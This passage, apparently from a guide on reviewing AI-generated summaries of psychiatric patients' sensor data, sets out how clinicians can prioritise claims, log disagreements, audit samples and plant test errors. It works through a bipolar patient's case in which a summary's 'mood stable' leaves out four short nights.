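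Asking the patient is the best way to catch a wrong explanation. The question should name the dates or the behaviour but not the AI's conclusion, as in "What was going on between 6 and 9 May?" Asking takes a minute or two if the patient is already there, and otherwise requires a phone call. Patients may have forgotten or may not want to say, so the answer is further evidence rather than proof. With the patient's permission, the clinician can also ask a partner or relative.

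### Which claims to check

Suppose a psychiatrist receives 20 summaries a day, each with 12 claims, and needs 30 seconds to check a claim. Checking every claim would take six minutes per summary, or two hours a day. MIND's expert said clinicians often have five minutes in total for a patient.

Hurrying through all 12 is a poor solution. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. The study recorded few such errors, so it could have missed an effect on frequency.

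It is better to leave the figures to software and check the remaining claims in order of importance. One simple method multiplies the chance that a claim is wrong by the harm it would do. Here are five claims from different patients' summaries, with invented scores:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong (0 to 100) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mood stable" | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| "Depressive symptoms worsening" | 45% | 20 | 9 |
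| "No thoughts of self-harm" | 3.5% | 100 | 3.5 |
| "Slept 7.0 hours on average" | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| "Walked 4,100 steps a day" | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

Checking a summary's reading of self-harm is a much higher priority than checking figures such as the step count because an error could do more harm, even though the two are similarly doubtful. A clinic may reasonably decide to ask about self-harm every time, whichever product it uses.

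Clinicians won't calculate these scores during a working day, but they can learn what raises them. A claim deserves more doubt if no sensor measures its subject, many days are missing, repeated runs give different results, or it contradicts what the clinician wrote down beforehand. Checking the top three claims in each summary would take 30 minutes a day instead of two hours.

This ranking covers only claims in the text. To catch omissions, the clinician also needs to look directly at the data they would most regret missing for that patient, such as a chart of nightly sleep for someone with bipolar disorder. Reviewing 20 charts at 15 seconds each takes five minutes.

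### Logs, audits and planted errors

Some faults become visible only across many patients, so a clinic should record when clinicians disagree with a summary. A useful log would offer "accepted in part" as well as "accepted" and "rejected", because clinicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) often moved their plan towards the AI's advice without adopting it completely. It would also include a short menu of reasons, such as a wrong figure, a missing fact or a wrong explanation. Choosing from the menu takes about ten seconds. Accepting a summary should take as many clicks as rejecting it.

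A very low rate of disagreement with a system's output can be a warning. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high-risk reoffended. Much of that agreement may have been correct judgments about low-risk prisoners, so the low rate justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that officials were careless.

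A log contains only the errors someone noticed. To find the others, the clinic has to audit a random sample that includes summaries clinicians accepted. If 5% of summaries have a serious error, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. At six minutes each, 60 full checks take six hours, which a clinic might manage once a quarter.

The auditor should read the data before the summary. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI-written clinical documentation, identifies omission and silent restructuring as typical faults in such documentation. An auditor who already knows the data is more likely to notice these faults.

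A clinic can plant errors in summaries to measure how well reviewers catch them. The mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* used wrong suggestions to measure how often radiologists were misled, and a clinic could do something similar with summaries of invented patients. Using real patients would be riskier, because a planted error might affect treatment before anyone corrected it. Staff should know that the clinic runs such tests, or they may feel tricked.

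The results also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and report 9 real errors over the same period. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, and reviewers missed 6. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so the total number of real errors could be between about 12 and 23. Planting only wrong figures would overstate the catch rate, so some planted errors should be missing facts.

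*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists priority questions for research, including whether clinicians detect deliberately wrong AI suggestions and what effect seeing AI advice first has.

### From "mood stable" to a note in the record

Suppose patient B has bipolar disorder and is due to see a psychiatrist on 15 May. The summary for the past fortnight reads, "Sleep averaged seven hours, mood stable." The software checks find no fault with it. The average is correct, all 14 nights have data, and five runs give much the same text. The rest of the review depends on the psychiatrist:

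| Step | Time | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a view first | 30 seconds | Tests in other fields, with mixed results |
| Split the summary into claims | 10 seconds | Reasoning |
| Open the nightly sleep values | 30 seconds | Clinicians liked such links in MIND, but the study didn't test whether they catch errors |
| Open the mood ratings | 30 seconds | As for the sleep values |
| Compare other data without merging them | 30 seconds | Reasoning |
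| Ask B | 2 minutes | Reasoning and clinicians' experience |
| Write the note and log the disagreement | 1 minute | Reasoning |

The whole review takes just over five minutes, about two of them before B arrives.

Before opening the summary, the psychiatrist writes, "Well in April. Main risk is hypomania, so look for short nights." They then read the summary and separate its claim about sleep from its claim about mood.

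The link under the sleep claim opens a 14-night chart, where the four short nights, from 6 to 9 May, are easy to see.

The link under "mood stable" leads to daily ratings from B's phone. The ratings barely vary, but they cover only ten of the 14 days. They are missing for 6 to 9 May, the four days that matter most, when B may have been too busy, too tired or too elated to answer. The ratings therefore support "mood stable" only for the other ten days.

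B's step count was higher than usual on two of those days, but phone use didn't change. The psychiatrist notes both and doesn't try to draw a single conclusion from them.

When B arrives, the psychiatrist asks, "What was going on between 6 and 9 May?" B says their daughter had a high fever and they were up with her every night. B felt exhausted during the day and slept normally once she recovered. The psychiatrist asks about energy, racing thoughts and spending, and B reports no change in any. If B had felt rested after three hours' sleep, the psychiatrist would have gone through the remaining symptoms of hypomania and, with B's permission, called B's partner.

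The signature alone would have put "mood stable" into the record. The psychiatrist writes this instead:

> Watch data cover all 14 nights from 1 to 14 May. Sleep averaged 7.0 hours, but fell to about 3 hours a night from 6 to 9 May. There are no mood ratings for those four days, and ratings were steady on the other ten. B reports caring for a sick child and having felt exhausted, and denies increased energy, racing thoughts or unusual spending. There is no evidence of hypomania today. The AI summary omitted the short nights and reported "mood stable" without mood ratings for those dates. A nurse will call on 22 May to ask about sleep and mood.

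In the log, the psychiatrist chooses "accepted in part" and gives the reason as "missing fact".
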